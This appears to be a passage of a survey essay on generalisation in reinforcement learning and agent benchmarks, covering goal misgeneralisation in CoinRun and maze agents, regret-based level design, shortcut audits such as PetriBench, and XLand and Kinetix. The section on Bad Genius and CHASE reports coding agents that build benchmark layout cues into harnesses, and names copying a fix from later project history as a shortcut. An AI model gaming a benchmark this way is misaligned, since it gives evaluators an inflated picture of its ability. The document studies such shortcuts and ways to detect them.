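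Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training for the worst case instead of the average. The regret of a policy on a level is the difference between the best possible return there and the return the policy gets. Write $V^*(\ell)$ for the best possible return on level $\ell$ and $V(\pi,\ell)$ for the return of policy $\pi$. Minimax regret training looks for the policy that solves

$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{\ell}\;\bigl[V^*(\ell)-V(\pi,\ell)\bigr]$$

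Suppose a mouse always goes to the corner and never finds the cheese in the 2% of mazes where it is elsewhere. Its average regret is only 0.02, but its worst regret is 1. An opponent that picks the levels with the highest regret will keep presenting mazes with moved cheese until the mouse learns to look for it. Picking the levels with the lowest return would work less well, because the opponent could get stuck on levels that offer little reward to any agent. Those levels have low regret, so an opponent that picks by regret wouldn't choose them.

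If the agent can see the whole level, a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax optimum is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best return on any mixture of levels from the same space. Existing methods only approximate the minimax optimum. One stores levels on which the agent's estimated regret is high and trains on them repeatedly. Another, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to the stored levels. In the corner game, all the regret-based methods produced agents that went to the cheese when only 1% of levels were separating. With exact regrets, computed by a program that solves each level, ACCEL succeeded in all three games even when only 1 in 100,000 levels was separating.

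Exact regrets are seldom available, so the practical substitute is the highest return the agent has ever achieved on a level minus its current average return there. In keys and chests, agents seldom achieve a high return by luck on levels with few chests, so the estimated regret for those levels was misleadingly low. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training on random levels.

Regret-based training also requires that the generator or the edits can produce separating levels for the opponent to choose. The published version of CoinRun can't produce any, so someone would first have to change the program to let it move the coin. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that the reward is correct on separating levels, but a designer who has never thought about those levels can't be sure that it is.

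Armstrong and colleagues tried to do without rewards on the altered levels. Their agent explored 50 levels with moved coins, and an algorithm called ACE compared the agent's observations with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training. ACE produced two possible reward functions, in effect one for reaching the end of the level and one for getting the coin. A person can pick the right one from a pair of pictures. After further training on that reward, the agent collected 71.70% of moved coins. An agent that hedged between the two rewards, with no human choice, collected 65.42%. ACE is the proprietary product of a company that employs some of the researchers, so these results need independent confirmation. The human choice also works only if ACE has already found both candidates.

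### Looking inside the agent

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied one of Langosco's maze agents, which had trained with the cheese somewhere in the 5-by-5 region at the top right. In about 5,000 test mazes where the routes to the cheese and the top-right corner diverged, the agent went to the cheese 71.4% of the time. So agents do not always ignore the cheese, at least when its position varied a little during training.

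The agent's choice at the fork depended partly on distance. Mini and colleagues predicted it with 82.4% accuracy from three distances in each maze, including the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese. The straight-line distance improved the prediction even after they allowed for the length of the walk, as if the cheese attracted the agent more when it was close by in the picture. They conclude that the network pursues more than one goal, depending on the situation. An average success rate on moved cheese would hide this, because the average depends on how often the test puts the cheese nearby.

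Mini and colleagues then looked for the part of the network that represents the cheese's location. Halfway through, the network has 128 grids of numbers, called channels, and in eleven of them high values mark where the cheese is. When the researchers replaced these eleven with values from a maze with the cheese somewhere else, the agent's most probable move at the fork changed in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the values came from a maze with the cheese in the same place. Raising just one of the 32,768 numbers in the 128 channels often sent the mouse to a different part of the maze. The network still represented the cheese's location and the agent often acted on it, so the proxy had not replaced the intended goal.

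An agent's representation of its route is less informative about its goal. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that simple classifiers can predict an agent's upcoming moves and box pushes from its internal state in *Sokoban*, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) uses a similar method to estimate a language model's distance from the goal in grid worlds to within about three steps. But if the cheese is always in the corner, a planned route to the cheese is the same as a planned route to the corner. These methods, too, can identify the goal only with levels where the possible goals are in different places.

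An exception is a policy simple enough to read in full. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trains agents whose policy is a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no tests on what the agent observes. In a small grid world where the goal and a patch of lava never move, the tree solved the level, but the researchers saw from reading it that it did not express the general aim of avoiding lava and reaching the goal. They saw this before they built any levels with the goal and lava elsewhere. Researchers can't read a network like Langosco's, which has 3.5 million parameters, in this way.

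## Can an agent exploit the regularities of the generator?

An agent that runs past a moved coin still has its skills but is pursuing the wrong goal. Another agent may get the result its designers wanted by relying on a shortcut, a cue that reveals the right action. An agent that depends on a shortcut loses its skills when the cue disappears.

### Playing by the scoreboard

In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) trained agents on 47 hand-designed levels of *Sonic the Hedgehog*. They rewarded the agents for moving to the right and trained them until the reward reached 5,000. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the picture that most affect an agent's choices, then highlighted the scoreboard and timer in the corner.

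An agent that saw only the scoreboard could also reach 5,000 in training. The game responds the same way every time, so each timer reading matches a particular point in a practised run. The agent presumably used the timer to keep its place in a memorised series of moves.

Song and colleagues then covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training. The average reward on 11 unseen levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 with the small Atari network and from 1,130 to 1,250 with IMPALA. Both gains are more than twice the standard deviation of 40 between training runs. But the agents still scored far less than 5,000, even allowing for test episodes that began at different points in the levels, so the scoreboard was only a small part of the problem. The saliency maps had also highlighted clouds and background textures, which slide backwards as Sonic runs forwards, so an agent that can't see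 the timer can still rely on other signs of progress.

### The same game in different decoration

Song and colleagues call this fault observational overfitting. The agent links reward to features of the picture that have no effect on how the game works. To study it separately from other kinds of overfitting, they keep the game fixed and change only what the agent sees. If $s$ is the true state of the game and $\theta$ identifies the level, the agent observes

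$$\phi_\theta(s)=h\bigl(f(s),\,g_\theta(s)\bigr)$$

Here $f$ produces the features that look the same in every level, such as the character and the monsters. The function $g_\theta$ produces the features that change from level to level, such as the background, and $h$ combines the two into one picture. A policy that ignores $g_\theta$ plays identically in every level, so its generalisation gap is zero.

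Their main mathematical example is a linear-quadratic regulator, a standard control problem in which an agent steers a system to minimise a penalty. The state consists of 100 numbers, but the agent sees 1,100. A fixed matrix $W_c$ turns the state into 100 of these, and a matrix $W_\theta$, which is different in each level, turns it into the other 1,000. Neither matrix loses information, because $W_c^\top W_c=W_\theta^\top W_\theta=I$.

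Suppose the best action is $Ps$, for some matrix $P$. The agent can work it out from the fixed features, from the level's own features, or from a mixture with weight $\alpha$ on the fixed ones:

$$\alpha P W_c^\top (W_c s)+(1-\alpha)P W_\theta^\top (W_\theta s)=Ps$$

With one training level, every value of $\alpha$ gives perfect play, so the training score can't be used to choose between them. In a new level $\theta'$, the second term becomes $(1-\alpha)P W_\theta^\top W_{\theta'}s$. Because the two matrices are unrelated, $W_\theta^\top W_{\theta'}$ is not the identity, and the agent chooses a wrong action unless $\alpha=1$.

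In the experiments, the gap grew roughly with the square root of the number of level-specific features. Song and colleagues proved that ordinary training from random starting weights must leave a gap in a one-step version of the problem. In the full problem, adding layers to the policy reduced the gap, even though the policy could compute the same functions without them.

They also tested how well different networks could use level-specific features alone, by showing them pictures made only from $g_\theta$. On one control problem, the small Atari network could learn 30 levels this way but not 50. IMPALA could learn two but not five, and a larger version could not learn even two. On unseen CoinRun levels, the same three networks rank in the opposite order, with the larger IMPALA best. A network may generalise better because it has trouble using such cues, but three networks are too few to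 establish this.

### Which cues do unseen levels expose?

*Local Feature Swapping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes observational overfitting as reliance on a misleading signal that correlates with progress but does not generalise to new levels. However, some misleading signals still correlate with progress in new levels because the generator produces them there too.

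Suppose each level poses one choice between left and right, and the agent decides by looking for a dark patch on the wall. Let $q_{\text{train}}$ be the share of training levels in which the patch is on the correct side, and $q_{\text{unseen}}$ the share of unseen levels. These shares are also the agent's success rates, so

$$\mathrm{GenGap}=q_{\text{train}}-q_{\text{unseen}}$$

If the patch happens to be on the correct side in every training level, an agent that follows it succeeds in all of those levels but in only about half of the unseen ones, so the shortcut is detectable as a gap of about 50 points.

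Such coincidences are common when there are few training levels. A yes-or-no feature unrelated to the answer will match it, or match its opposite, in all of $n$ levels with probability $2^{1-n}$. If a picture contains 1,000 such independent features, about two will match in a training set of 10 levels. With 20 levels, the chance that any will match is about 1 in 500. Larger training sets therefore help in part because they eliminate accidental cues.

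More levels do not help if the generator itself makes the patch match the exit. A programmer might place the exit and then, through an oversight, always draw the patch on the same side. An agent that followed the patch would succeed in 100% of training and unseen levels, so the gap would be zero however many levels the generator supplied. If the patch were correct in only 90% of levels, the agent would succeed in 90% of training and unseen levels, and would still beat random play and a policy trained without observations. To find such a cue, someone has to examine the generator or change what it produces.

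### An audit of a generator

In *PetriBench*, Koussios, Jäger and colleagues (2026) looked for shortcuts in their own generator of reasoning problems for language models. Each problem is about a Petri net, a diagram that engineers use to model systems such as communication protocols and production lines. A net has places, which hold tokens, and transitions. A transition can fire when each of its input places has enough tokens. Firing removes those tokens and adds others to the output places. The language model is given the net as a list of places, transitions and connections, and answers a question such as whether the net can reach a deadlock, where no transition can fire. The benchmark has 4,800 nets with one question each.

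If the researchers had drawn nets at random and sorted them by answer, nets with different answers might also have differed in size or some other obvious way. For most questions, they instead build a small core that settles the answer, then add paths, cycles and branches that cannot change it. One question is whether a net is bounded, meaning that no place can accumulate tokens without limit. To build a bounded net, they give each place $p$ a positive weight $w_p$ and allow only transitions that never increase

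$$V(M)=\sum_p w_p M(p)$$

where $M(p)$ is the number of tokens in place $p$. Since the weighted total cannot rise, no place can fill up forever. To build an unbounded net, they include a series of firings that can repeat indefinitely and leaves more tokens somewhere each time. They make bounded and unbounded nets in pairs of similar size.

The generator also adds distractors, which are connected to the rest of the net but do not affect the answer. Finally, it shuffles the numbers that identify places and transitions, so that a model cannot tell in what order the generator built them. A separate solver checks the answers. Questions about how many states a net can reach are an exception to this method, because any addition that can fire may change the answer. For those questions, the generator builds a random net and the solver computes the number.

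Koussios and colleagues then tried to predict the answers without reasoning about the nets. They gave simple linear models only counts, such as the numbers of places, transitions, connections and tokens, plus any numbers stated in the question when the answer was a number. The table shows these models' gains over a trivial baseline, in percentage points.

| Question | Gain from simple counts |
|---|---|
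| Is the net bounded? | −3.83 |
| Can the net reach a deadlock? | −4.83 |
| Is it impossible for this transition ever to fire? | +4.00 |
| Can this transition always fire again eventually? | +2.50 |
| How many states can the net reach within three firings? | +0.08 |
| How few firings put enough tokens in a given place? | +1.08 |

There are 600 nets for each yes-or-no question. If the test used all of them, chance alone would often move a score by two points, so a four-point gain is at most weak evidence of a leak.

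The audit rules out shortcuts based on a weighted sum of these counts, but not those based on how the parts connect. Every deadlock problem, for example, consists mainly of units that each need two shared resources. In nets that can reach a deadlock, the resources link the units in a ring, so each unit can hold one resource while waiting for the one its neighbour holds. In the other nets, the units take resources in an order that makes this impossible. A program designed around this pattern could look for the ring and answer without exploring the net's behaviour. It might then fail on a net from another source that deadlocks for a different reason.

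Some of the generator's recipes are hard to detect. A transition may never be able to fire again because a token it needs has left through a one-way exit. Looking for exits isn't enough to identify these cases, because nets where the transition stays usable can also contain exits that never open. Koussios and colleagues acknowledge that someone could in principle recover parts of any generator's procedure instead of solving its problems. They claim only that basic counts do not reveal the answers.

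Their tests of language models suggest that the answers are also not obvious. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 25%, the score expected from guessing, with its internal reasoning switched off. With the highest reasoning setting, it scored 77.8% on the hardest nets. But the models saw no solved examples, so they had little chance to learn the generator's regularities from the test. The generator is public, and a model trained on thousands of its nets might learn patterns that a linear model cannot detect.

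### Does success require knowledge of the world?

People may also credit an agent with knowledge that its tasks never required. *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tests this with Task2Quiz, which gives an agent a set of tasks in a text game, then a quiz about the game's world. A program generates rooms, doors, containers and keys, and keeps a complete record of them. It then picks tasks that together take the agent to as many of the reachable rooms and objects as possible. A typical task is to pick up a key from the canteen floor.

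After the tasks, the agent answers questions about where things are, how the rooms connect, which key fits which lock, and whether something is open or locked. If the agent had no chance to learn a fact, for instance because it never entered the room, the correct answer is "non-answerable". The benchmark contains 30 worlds, 224 tasks and 1,967 questions. The table gives success rates in per cent for the four models without added memory software.

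| Model | Tasks | Whole quiz | Locations of objects | Properties, such as locked or open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 68.8 | 50.2 | 62.5 | 35.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 63.8 | 54.3 | 68.4 | 27.6 |
| GLM-4.6 | 61.2 | 52.4 | 62.9 | 35.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 34.4 | 58.6 | 63.4 | 43.7 |

The model that completed the most tasks had the lowest quiz score, and the model that completed the fewest had the highest. GLM-4.6 completed every task in the smallest worlds and far fewer in the largest, but its quiz score changed much less. Liu and colleagues conclude that task success is a poor substitute for measuring what an agent knows about its world. They think the main obstacle is too little exploration, because the agents did worst on properties they could discover only by trying something, such as opening a box.

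The quiz scores are also an imperfect measure of knowledge. Liu and colleagues found that agents often got questions about directions and connections right by answering "non-answerable". An agent that fails most of its tasks probably sees less of the world, so "non-answerable" is more often the correct answer for it. Qwen3-32B's high score may therefore partly reflect how little it saw. An agent that answers the quiz without playing would be a useful comparison.

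A low quiz score also doesn't prove that an agent used a shortcut. A person sent to fetch a key might do so efficiently without noticing whether the boxes along the way were locked. But the results show that an agent can complete many of these tasks without the knowledge the quiz tests, so researchers should not infer from an agent's success that it has that knowledge. All four models date from 2025, and newer ones may explore more.

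### Changing the format and keeping the tasks

If every task in a benchmark contains the same cue, researchers can look for it by changing the format the tasks share. In *Bad Genius*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) do this for language-model agents. Such an agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that supplies the model's instructions, memory, search and tools. Developers can have a coding agent rewrite the harness repeatedly and keep the versions that score best on a benchmark. The coding agent may then build the benchmark's peculiarities into the harness.

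The OfficeQA benchmark asks questions about US Treasury documents. In its text files, 95.2% of the notes stating a table's units appear directly before the table. A harness could therefore prompt the model to look for units just above each table. Testing on held-out questions would not expose this reliance on layout, because those questions use the same files.

Zhu and colleagues measure how much of a harness's improvement survives a change of format. Let $R(H)$ be the score of the improved harness on the original benchmark, $R(H_0)$ the score of the harness it started from, and $R_b$ the corresponding scores after the change. The lost gain is

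$$\Delta_b=\bigl[R(H)-R(H_0)\bigr]-\bigl[R_b(H)-R_b(H_0)\bigr]$$

A new format might make the benchmark harder for any harness. The formula corrects for this, because equal drops in the two harnesses' scores cancel out.

In CHASE, a procedure from Zhu and colleagues, a second coding agent searches for format changes that destroy the harness's gain. A program rejects any change that alters the questions, the answers, the information available or the scoring. If the loss also appears on fresh questions, later versions of the harness must keep their gains under the new format too.

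The clearest results come from Syn-Ledger, a set of generated bookkeeping problems with shortcuts that the researchers planted and can remove. The table shows accuracy in per cent on 208 problems. HarnessEvolve, another method for improving harnesses, checks its changes on held-out tasks.

| Harness | Shortcuts present | Shortcuts removed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.9 | 15.2 |
| Improved by HarnessEvolve | 93.6 | 18.3 |
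| Improved by CHASE | 87.2 | 38.3 |

HarnessEvolve appeared to improve the original harness by 11.7 points, but only 3.0 points of that gain remained without the shortcuts. The gain from CHASE grew from 5.3 points to 23.1.

Removing the shortcuts lowered the original harness's score by 67 points. If removing them changed nothing else, most of the model's success depended on shortcuts even before anyone tried to improve the harness. The lost-gain formula leaves out this drop because it subtracts the original harness's score under each format. To show whether an agent relies on shortcuts, and not only whether an improvement does, researchers also need to report the raw scores.

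The evidence from existing benchmarks is weaker. On SWE-Bench Pro, where agents repair software, the researchers changed the format of the problem descriptions and the order of fields in tool output. HarnessEvolve's gain fell from 8.57 points to 3.81, while CHASE's fell from 11.43 to 10.48. The test had 21 tasks with five attempts each, so HarnessEvolve went from nine extra successes in 105 attempts to four.

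An early CHASE harness raised the score on 49 OfficeQA questions by 8.16 points, but lowered it by 5.10 points when the format of the search results changed. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the harness relied on the usual position of units and notes. The experiment shows only that the harness was sensitive to the format, and it could have been sensitive because it handled the new format poorly.

### When is it legitimate to use shared structure?

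Zhu and colleagues consider some uses of a benchmark's regularities legitimate adaptation and others shortcuts. In a multiple-choice test, they accept writing the answer in the form the scoring program expects, but not favouring option C because it is often correct. In a software benchmark, an agent may learn how a project runs its tests, but it should not copy the repair from a later version left in the project's history.

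They distinguish the two by asking whether solving the task requires the information. They also allow an agent to rely on a feature that is guaranteed to be present wherever the agent will be used. This exception matters because useful methods often rely on structure that the task doesn't strictly require. For example, a mouse can find cheese without following the wall, but following it is sensible if the mouse will only ever meet mazes without loops.

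A simpler criterion is that an agent can legitimately use shared structure if that structure also holds in every setting covered by the claim about its ability. Whether using a regularity counts as a shortcut therefore depends on the claim.

| Regularity | Legitimate if the claim is that the agent can | A shortcut if the claim is that the agent can |
|---|---|---|
| The mazes have no loops | Find cheese in mazes without loops | Find cheese in any maze |
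| A compass points to the carrot in Jumper | Play Jumper | Find its way through caves without a compass |
| Units come just before the table | Answer questions about files in this format | Answer questions about financial documents generally |
| Deadlocks come from rings of shared resources | Solve PetriBench's deadlock problems | Recognise a deadlock in any Petri net |

This criterion excuses any shortcut if the claim is narrow enough. The agent that follows the dark patch can solve that generator's levels, but few people would care about such a narrow ability, and stating the claim precisely makes that obvious. The criterion rules out measuring success on one generator's levels and then claiming a general ability to navigate.

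A more serious difficulty is that testers often don't know which regularities hold outside the benchmark. They may not even have noticed a regularity, such as a cue left by a programming mistake. In that case they can't apply the criterion until an audit or a change of format reveals the cue.

Many regularities also hold only most of the time. An agent that looks for units just above each table will usually find them in the OfficeQA files, but it may fail on almost every document from an organisation that prints units below its tables. Testers cannot estimate how often that will happen from the success rate on the original files, so they have to sample documents from other organisations to make the broader claim.

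## Does skill carry over to levels the generator could not have made?

An agent that relies on a shortcut or pursues the wrong goal may have trained on too little variety. On this view, a broader generator would produce more capable agents. Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) take this position in *Kinetix*. They count CoinRun among the many environments that offer a narrow and uniform set of situations, which they say limits how far agents can generalise.

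Unseen levels from the same generator cannot show whether skill carries over to levels it could not have made, so researchers have tested trained agents on levels that people designed by hand. The 2020 Procgen competition was a different kind of test, because agents trained on the withheld games before being tested on them.

Some hand-made levels contain things the generator cannot produce, while others are levels it could produce but almost never would. If a level depends on ten independent choices, each with a one in ten chance of coming out right, the generator will make it about once in ten billion attempts. Such a level has practically no effect on the average score over generated levels, so a hand-made copy can still be a demanding test.

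### Four arcade games

Justesen and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in 2018, using simplified versions of four arcade games. In Solarfox the player collects gems while dodging bullets, and in Zelda the player takes a key past enemies to a door. In Boulderdash the player digs up gems among falling boulders, and in Frogs the player crosses roads and rivers. Each game came with five human-designed levels. The researchers studied these levels to write a generator for each game, then trained agents on a new generated level in every episode.

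The table compares scores on the hardest generated levels with scores on the human-designed ones, on a scale where random play is 0 and the highest possible score is 100. For each game, it reports the training method that did best on the hardest generated levels.

| Game | Generated levels | Human-designed levels |
|---|---|---|
| Solarfox | 66 | 64 |
| Zelda | 65 | 28 |
| Boulderdash | 18 | 10 |
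| Frogs | 57 | 0 |

Skill carried over almost completely in Solarfox, partly in Zelda and not at all in Frogs, where the agents won 57% of the generated levels and none of the human-designed ones. Justesen and colleagues concluded that the outcome depends heavily on the generator's design.

Justesen and colleagues tested whether the results could be explained by how closely the human-designed levels resembled the generated ones. They generated 1,000 levels per game, reduced each one to a point on a two-dimensional map, and looked for clusters. The explanation fits some of the games. In Solarfox, the human-designed levels fell within clusters of generated ones. In Boulderdash, they were all far away, probably because people had left a fixed amount of open space while the generator made irregular caves. But in Zelda, the human-designed levels were not outliers, and the agents still lost more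 than half their advantage over random play. In Frogs, one human-designed level has a river on the starting row, which the generator never produces. The other four lay near a cluster of generated levels, and the agents failed on those too. Justesen and colleagues say the reason is unclear. The map records which object stands on which square, so it may miss differences that matter to a player.

Another result from Zelda suggests that training on a few relevant levels can prepare agents better than training on an endless supply of less relevant ones. Agents trained on four of the human-designed levels averaged 1.91 points on the fifth, while the best agents trained on generated levels averaged 0.96. Both scores are low out of a maximum of 8, and each is an average over only four trained agents.

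These networks were small and had limited training, so the scores are of historical interest. But the scores do show that success on a generator's levels can be a poor predictor of success on human-designed levels of the same game.

### XLand

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes XLand, DeepMind's far more ambitious attempt at a broad generator. Each task combines a three-dimensional world, a game and a set of other players. The generator lays out floors and ramps, scatters objects such as purple spheres and yellow pyramids, and gives each player a goal and a gadget that either freezes objects or sends things back to where they started.

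Goals consist of simple relations, such as holding a purple sphere, being near a yellow one or seeing an opponent. The generator can negate a relation, join several into an option that requires all of them, and offer several options. Write $\phi_{ij}(s)$ for relation $j$ of option $i$, with the value 1 if it holds in state $s$ and 0 otherwise. The player's reward at each step is then

$$r(s)=\max_i\,\min_j\,\phi_{ij}(s)$$

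The minimum over the relations in an option is 1 only if they all hold, and the maximum over the options is 1 if at least one option is complete. The agent sees its own goal but not the goals of other players. An episode lasts 900 steps, or two minutes, so the highest possible return is 900.

With about 200 basic relations and three options of three relations each, the generator can make more than 10<sup>37</sup> two-player games. Like a count of mazes, that figure overstates the variety, since many of the games differ only in the colours of the objects, and Stooke and colleagues expect colour to have little effect on difficulty. Other combinations change what a player must do. If two players want the same sphere, for example, a good player may have to guard it, steal it or settle for another option.

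Stooke and colleagues trained five successive generations of agents, using the best agent of each generation to help train the next. They tested the final agent on 11,746 generated tasks held out of training. It earned some reward in 95% of them, and the researchers judged the rest impossible even for a person. This is an easy standard to meet, because one rewarded step out of 900 is enough. The agent's median score was 112% of a reference value, which came from the best mixture of earlier agents rather than the highest possible score.

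The more relevant test used 42 tasks written by hand, many of them impossible or extremely unlikely for the training generator to produce. They included versions of hide and seek and capture the flag, neither of which the agent had played in training. The agent's average return was 585, at least 65% of what a perfect player could get.

The agent had never played the full game of hide and seek in training, but it had often been given the goal of seeing another player while that player pursued some other goal. Success at hide and seek is therefore closer to passing a combination holdout than to handling a wholly unfamiliar game.

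Other tasks contained situations that the generator ruled out. In one, the target was on a higher floor with no ramp leading up to it. The agent threw objects about until a slab came to rest against the upper floor, then froze the slab in place and walked up it. Stooke and colleagues present this as a case study without a success rate. They acknowledge that throwing objects about may have been the agent's general behaviour when it had no solution; if so, it solved the task by searching.

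The failures are more informative about what the agent had learned from its generator:

| Hand-written task | What the agent had to do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Gap | Bridge a chasm to reach an object | It fell in and could not get out |
| Several floors | Build more than one ramp | It never earned any reward |
| Following | Lead a player that follows it onto a particular floor | It never earned any reward |

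No training world contained a place that a player could not escape. Stooke and colleagues suggest that the agent behaved as if it could not get trapped. Like the coin's fixed position in CoinRun, the absence of traps was constant across every level the generator made, however much the terrain varied.

Further practice quickly fixed some of the weaknesses. On a selection of the hand-written tasks, the agent earned 39% of the maximum return without practice. After 100 million more steps on each task, which took about half an hour, it earned 77%, while a new agent trained from scratch for the same number of steps earned 9%. In an easy version of the task about following, the agent learned to lead the other player to the right floor. Its earlier training on many tasks had evidently taught it something useful there, even though it could not succeed at first.

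### Kinetix

XLand's code is not public, so outsiders cannot repeat these experiments, but Matthews and colleagues published the code for Kinetix, which generates two-dimensional physics problems from circles, polygons, joints and thrusters. The aim is always to make a green shape touch a blue one without touching a red one. The agent controls every motor and thruster, so it may have to drive a car in one level, swing an arm in the next and steer a rocket in another.

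The generator adds shapes one at a time, either loose or joined to an earlier shape. It guarantees one green shape, one blue shape and at least one motor or thruster, and it discards any level that is solved when the agent does nothing. It cannot easily detect impossible levels, so many remain. Matthews and colleagues trained agents for 5 billion steps and tested them on 74 hand-made levels, including versions of well-known control problems such as landing a spacecraft or making a two-legged figure walk.

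The agents solved most of the small hand-made levels without practice and fewer of the medium ones. They improved slowly and unevenly on the large ones during training. Matthews and colleagues suspect that larger random levels are more often impossible, which gives the agents less useful practice. A generator with a wider range can therefore be worse for training unless someone removes the useless levels.

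To check whether an agent had learned to control unfamiliar machines, researchers placed a machine below a target it could not reach and recorded whether the agent moved it directly underneath. They used 2,000 levels for each type of machine. The agent did well with a car and a thruster-driven craft, less well with a snake, and worst with random three-part machines. Under a random agent, the machine's position was unrelated to the target's. The weaker result with random machines is surprising if the agent had merely memorised common designs, because it trained on random machines. However, some of them may be almost impossible to steer.

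One hand-made level requires a car to back away from the target to gain enough speed for a jump. An agent trained only on this level for a billion steps never reached the target. The agent trained on random levels reached it about 5% of the time without having seen the level, and reliably after a little practice. Matthews and colleagues say that this effect occurred in only 2 of the 74 levels.

The generator could in principle have assembled any of the 74 levels by chance. The experiment shows that practice on random contraptions can carry over to designs that a person finds meaningful, but the agent never had to deal with a new kind of part or a new law of motion. Its observations also listed the position, speed and other physical properties of every part, so it did not have to recognise anything in a picture.

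XLand and Kinetix are good evidence that broad generators can produce skills useful in hand-made levels, but weaker evidence that breadth was the cause. In their main experiments, neither team trained the same agent for the same time on a narrower version of the generator and compared the results on the same hand-made levels. XLand also used a specialised network and several generations of agents, and Kinetix used billions of steps and a method for selecting levels.

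### A teacher that chooses the levels

Most levels from a very broad generator are too easy, too hard or impossible. Unsupervised environment design addresses this with a program called the teacher, which chooses levels for the agent, called the student. In a version Dennis and colleagues proposed in 2020, the teacher searches for levels with high regret, which is the gap between the best attainable return and the student's return.

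Training proceeds in rounds. The teacher proposes levels, perhaps at random or by editing earlier ones. The student plays them, and the teacher estimates the student's regret on each. The student then trains on the levels with the highest estimates. As it improves, its regret on those levels falls and other levels rank highest, so training gets harder without anyone having to define difficulty.

Matthews and colleagues used a different measure, called learnability. If the student solves a level with probability $p$, the level's learnability is $p(1-p)$, which is highest when the student succeeds half the time. The table compares the two measures on levels where success earns 1 point and failure earns 0.

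| Level | Best attainable return | Student's average return | Regret | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Half learned | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Possible but never solved | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With exact regret, the teacher would choose the level that the student could solve but never has. The usual substitute compares the student with its own best result, so a level the student has never solved appears to have zero regret, just like an impossible one. Learnability can't tell these two kinds of level apart either, but it needs only the student's success rate. It works for levels that end in either success or failure and have no randomness in how the world responds, and Kinetix meets both conditions.

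These experiments provide little evidence that choosing levels by regret improves performance on hand-made ones. In preliminary Kinetix trials, neither ACCEL nor PLR, which replays stored levels without editing them, did better than training on randomly drawn levels. Matthews and colleagues note that researchers had tried such methods mostly in simple grid worlds, and report that the methods tend to fail in a much more diverse set of tasks. These failures may be due more to poor estimates of regret than to a fault in the principle, since ACCEL with exact regrets did well in the small corner-and-cheese mazes of Abdel Sadek and colleagues.

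XLand's teacher ran the agent and a random player ten times each on a proposed task, rather than using either measure. It accepted the task only if the agent seldom scored very high, usually beat the random player by a set margin, and could not have scored well by playing randomly. This filter clearly helped, since removing it lowered a measure of the agent's weaker results by about 65%. But Stooke and colleagues measured that drop on generated tasks, and did not separately estimate the filter's effect on the hand-made ones.

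For the arcade games, Justesen and colleagues used a cruder teacher, which raised the difficulty setting by 0.01 after each win and lowered it by 0.01 after each loss. The next table directly compares average scores on the human-designed levels after this training with those after training at the highest difficulty throughout.

| Game | Always hardest | Adjusted to the agent | Random play |
|---|---|---|---|
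| Zelda | 1.4 | 2.4 | 0.1 |
| Solarfox | 28.4 | 17.3 | −2.5 |
| Boulderdash | 7.0 | 1.8 | 2.0 |

Adjusting the difficulty to the agent's success helped in Zelda. In Boulderdash, however, the difficulty never rose above 0.2, because the agent died as soon as boulders and enemies became common. It trained only on easy levels and ended up no better than random play on the human-designed ones. This kind of adjustment can therefore keep an agent on levels that are too easy to be useful.

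XLand's generator never made an inescapable chasm, so even an ideal teacher could not have given the agent practice with one. Current methods mostly filter a fixed supply of levels, so Matthews and colleagues call for research on programs that design levels intelligently.

### Does diversity change what the network learns?

Scores alone don't show whether training on varied levels gives an agent a better grasp of the game or only a larger set of reactions. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined the features in CoinRun agents. Features are the patterns that parts of a network respond to, and people can recognise some of them as an obstacle, an enemy or a coin. The paper's diversity hypothesis is that such interpretable features tend to arise if, and only if, the training levels are diverse enough at the same level of abstraction. Varying the obstacles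 should therefore produce recognisable obstacle features, but varying only the wall colours should not.

Their main evidence comes from agents that trained on different numbers of CoinRun levels. Agents with more training levels did better on unseen levels and also had more interpretable features. This is a correlation within one game, and people judged which features were interpretable. The number of levels is also an imperfect measure of diversity. More CoinRun levels bring more arrangements of crates and monsters but never a coin in a new place, and Langosco's agents ran past a moved coin even after training on 100,000 levels. So even if the hypothesis is right, more diversity in one respect need not produce the intended behaviour when something else changes.

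### More levels or more rules?

Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, argue that researchers have been increasing the wrong kind of variety. They call a new goal or starting position under the same rules a new task, and a change to the rules themselves a new environment. The rules include the available actions, their effects, what the agent can observe and what feedback it gets. They claim that agents need practice with many sets of rules to cope with unfamiliar ones.

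The box-pushing puzzle *Sokoban* illustrates the difference. A crate pushed into a corner is stuck for good. A new level moves the crates and walls, but the player should still keep crates out of corners unless there is a target there. If a new rule made three crates in a row disappear, a crate in a corner might no longer ruin the level, because two more crates could remove it. A player who had solved thousands of ordinary levels would have to reconsider the habit of avoiding corners, even though it had always worked.

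Generators described as broad differ greatly in what they vary. *Avalon* (Albrecht, Fetterman and colleagues, 2022), a set of survival tasks, keeps the rules fixed by design.

| Suite | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| XLand | Terrain, objects, goals, other players | Controls, physics, kinds of relation in the goals |
| Kinetix | Machines, obstacles, starting positions | Laws of motion, goal |
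| Avalon | The world around the agent | Reward, physics, actions |
| PuzzleJAX | Rules, objects, winning conditions, levels | Grid format, set of actions |

Avalon, a benchmark by Albrecht and colleagues, has 20 tasks, from eating and throwing to hunting and navigation, which differ only in the world the agent is placed in. Finding food behind an obstacle takes a different skill from finding it on open ground, so levels can vary in structure without new rules. Some tasks also combine skills from earlier ones. Standard agents made progress on most tasks but remained far below human players.

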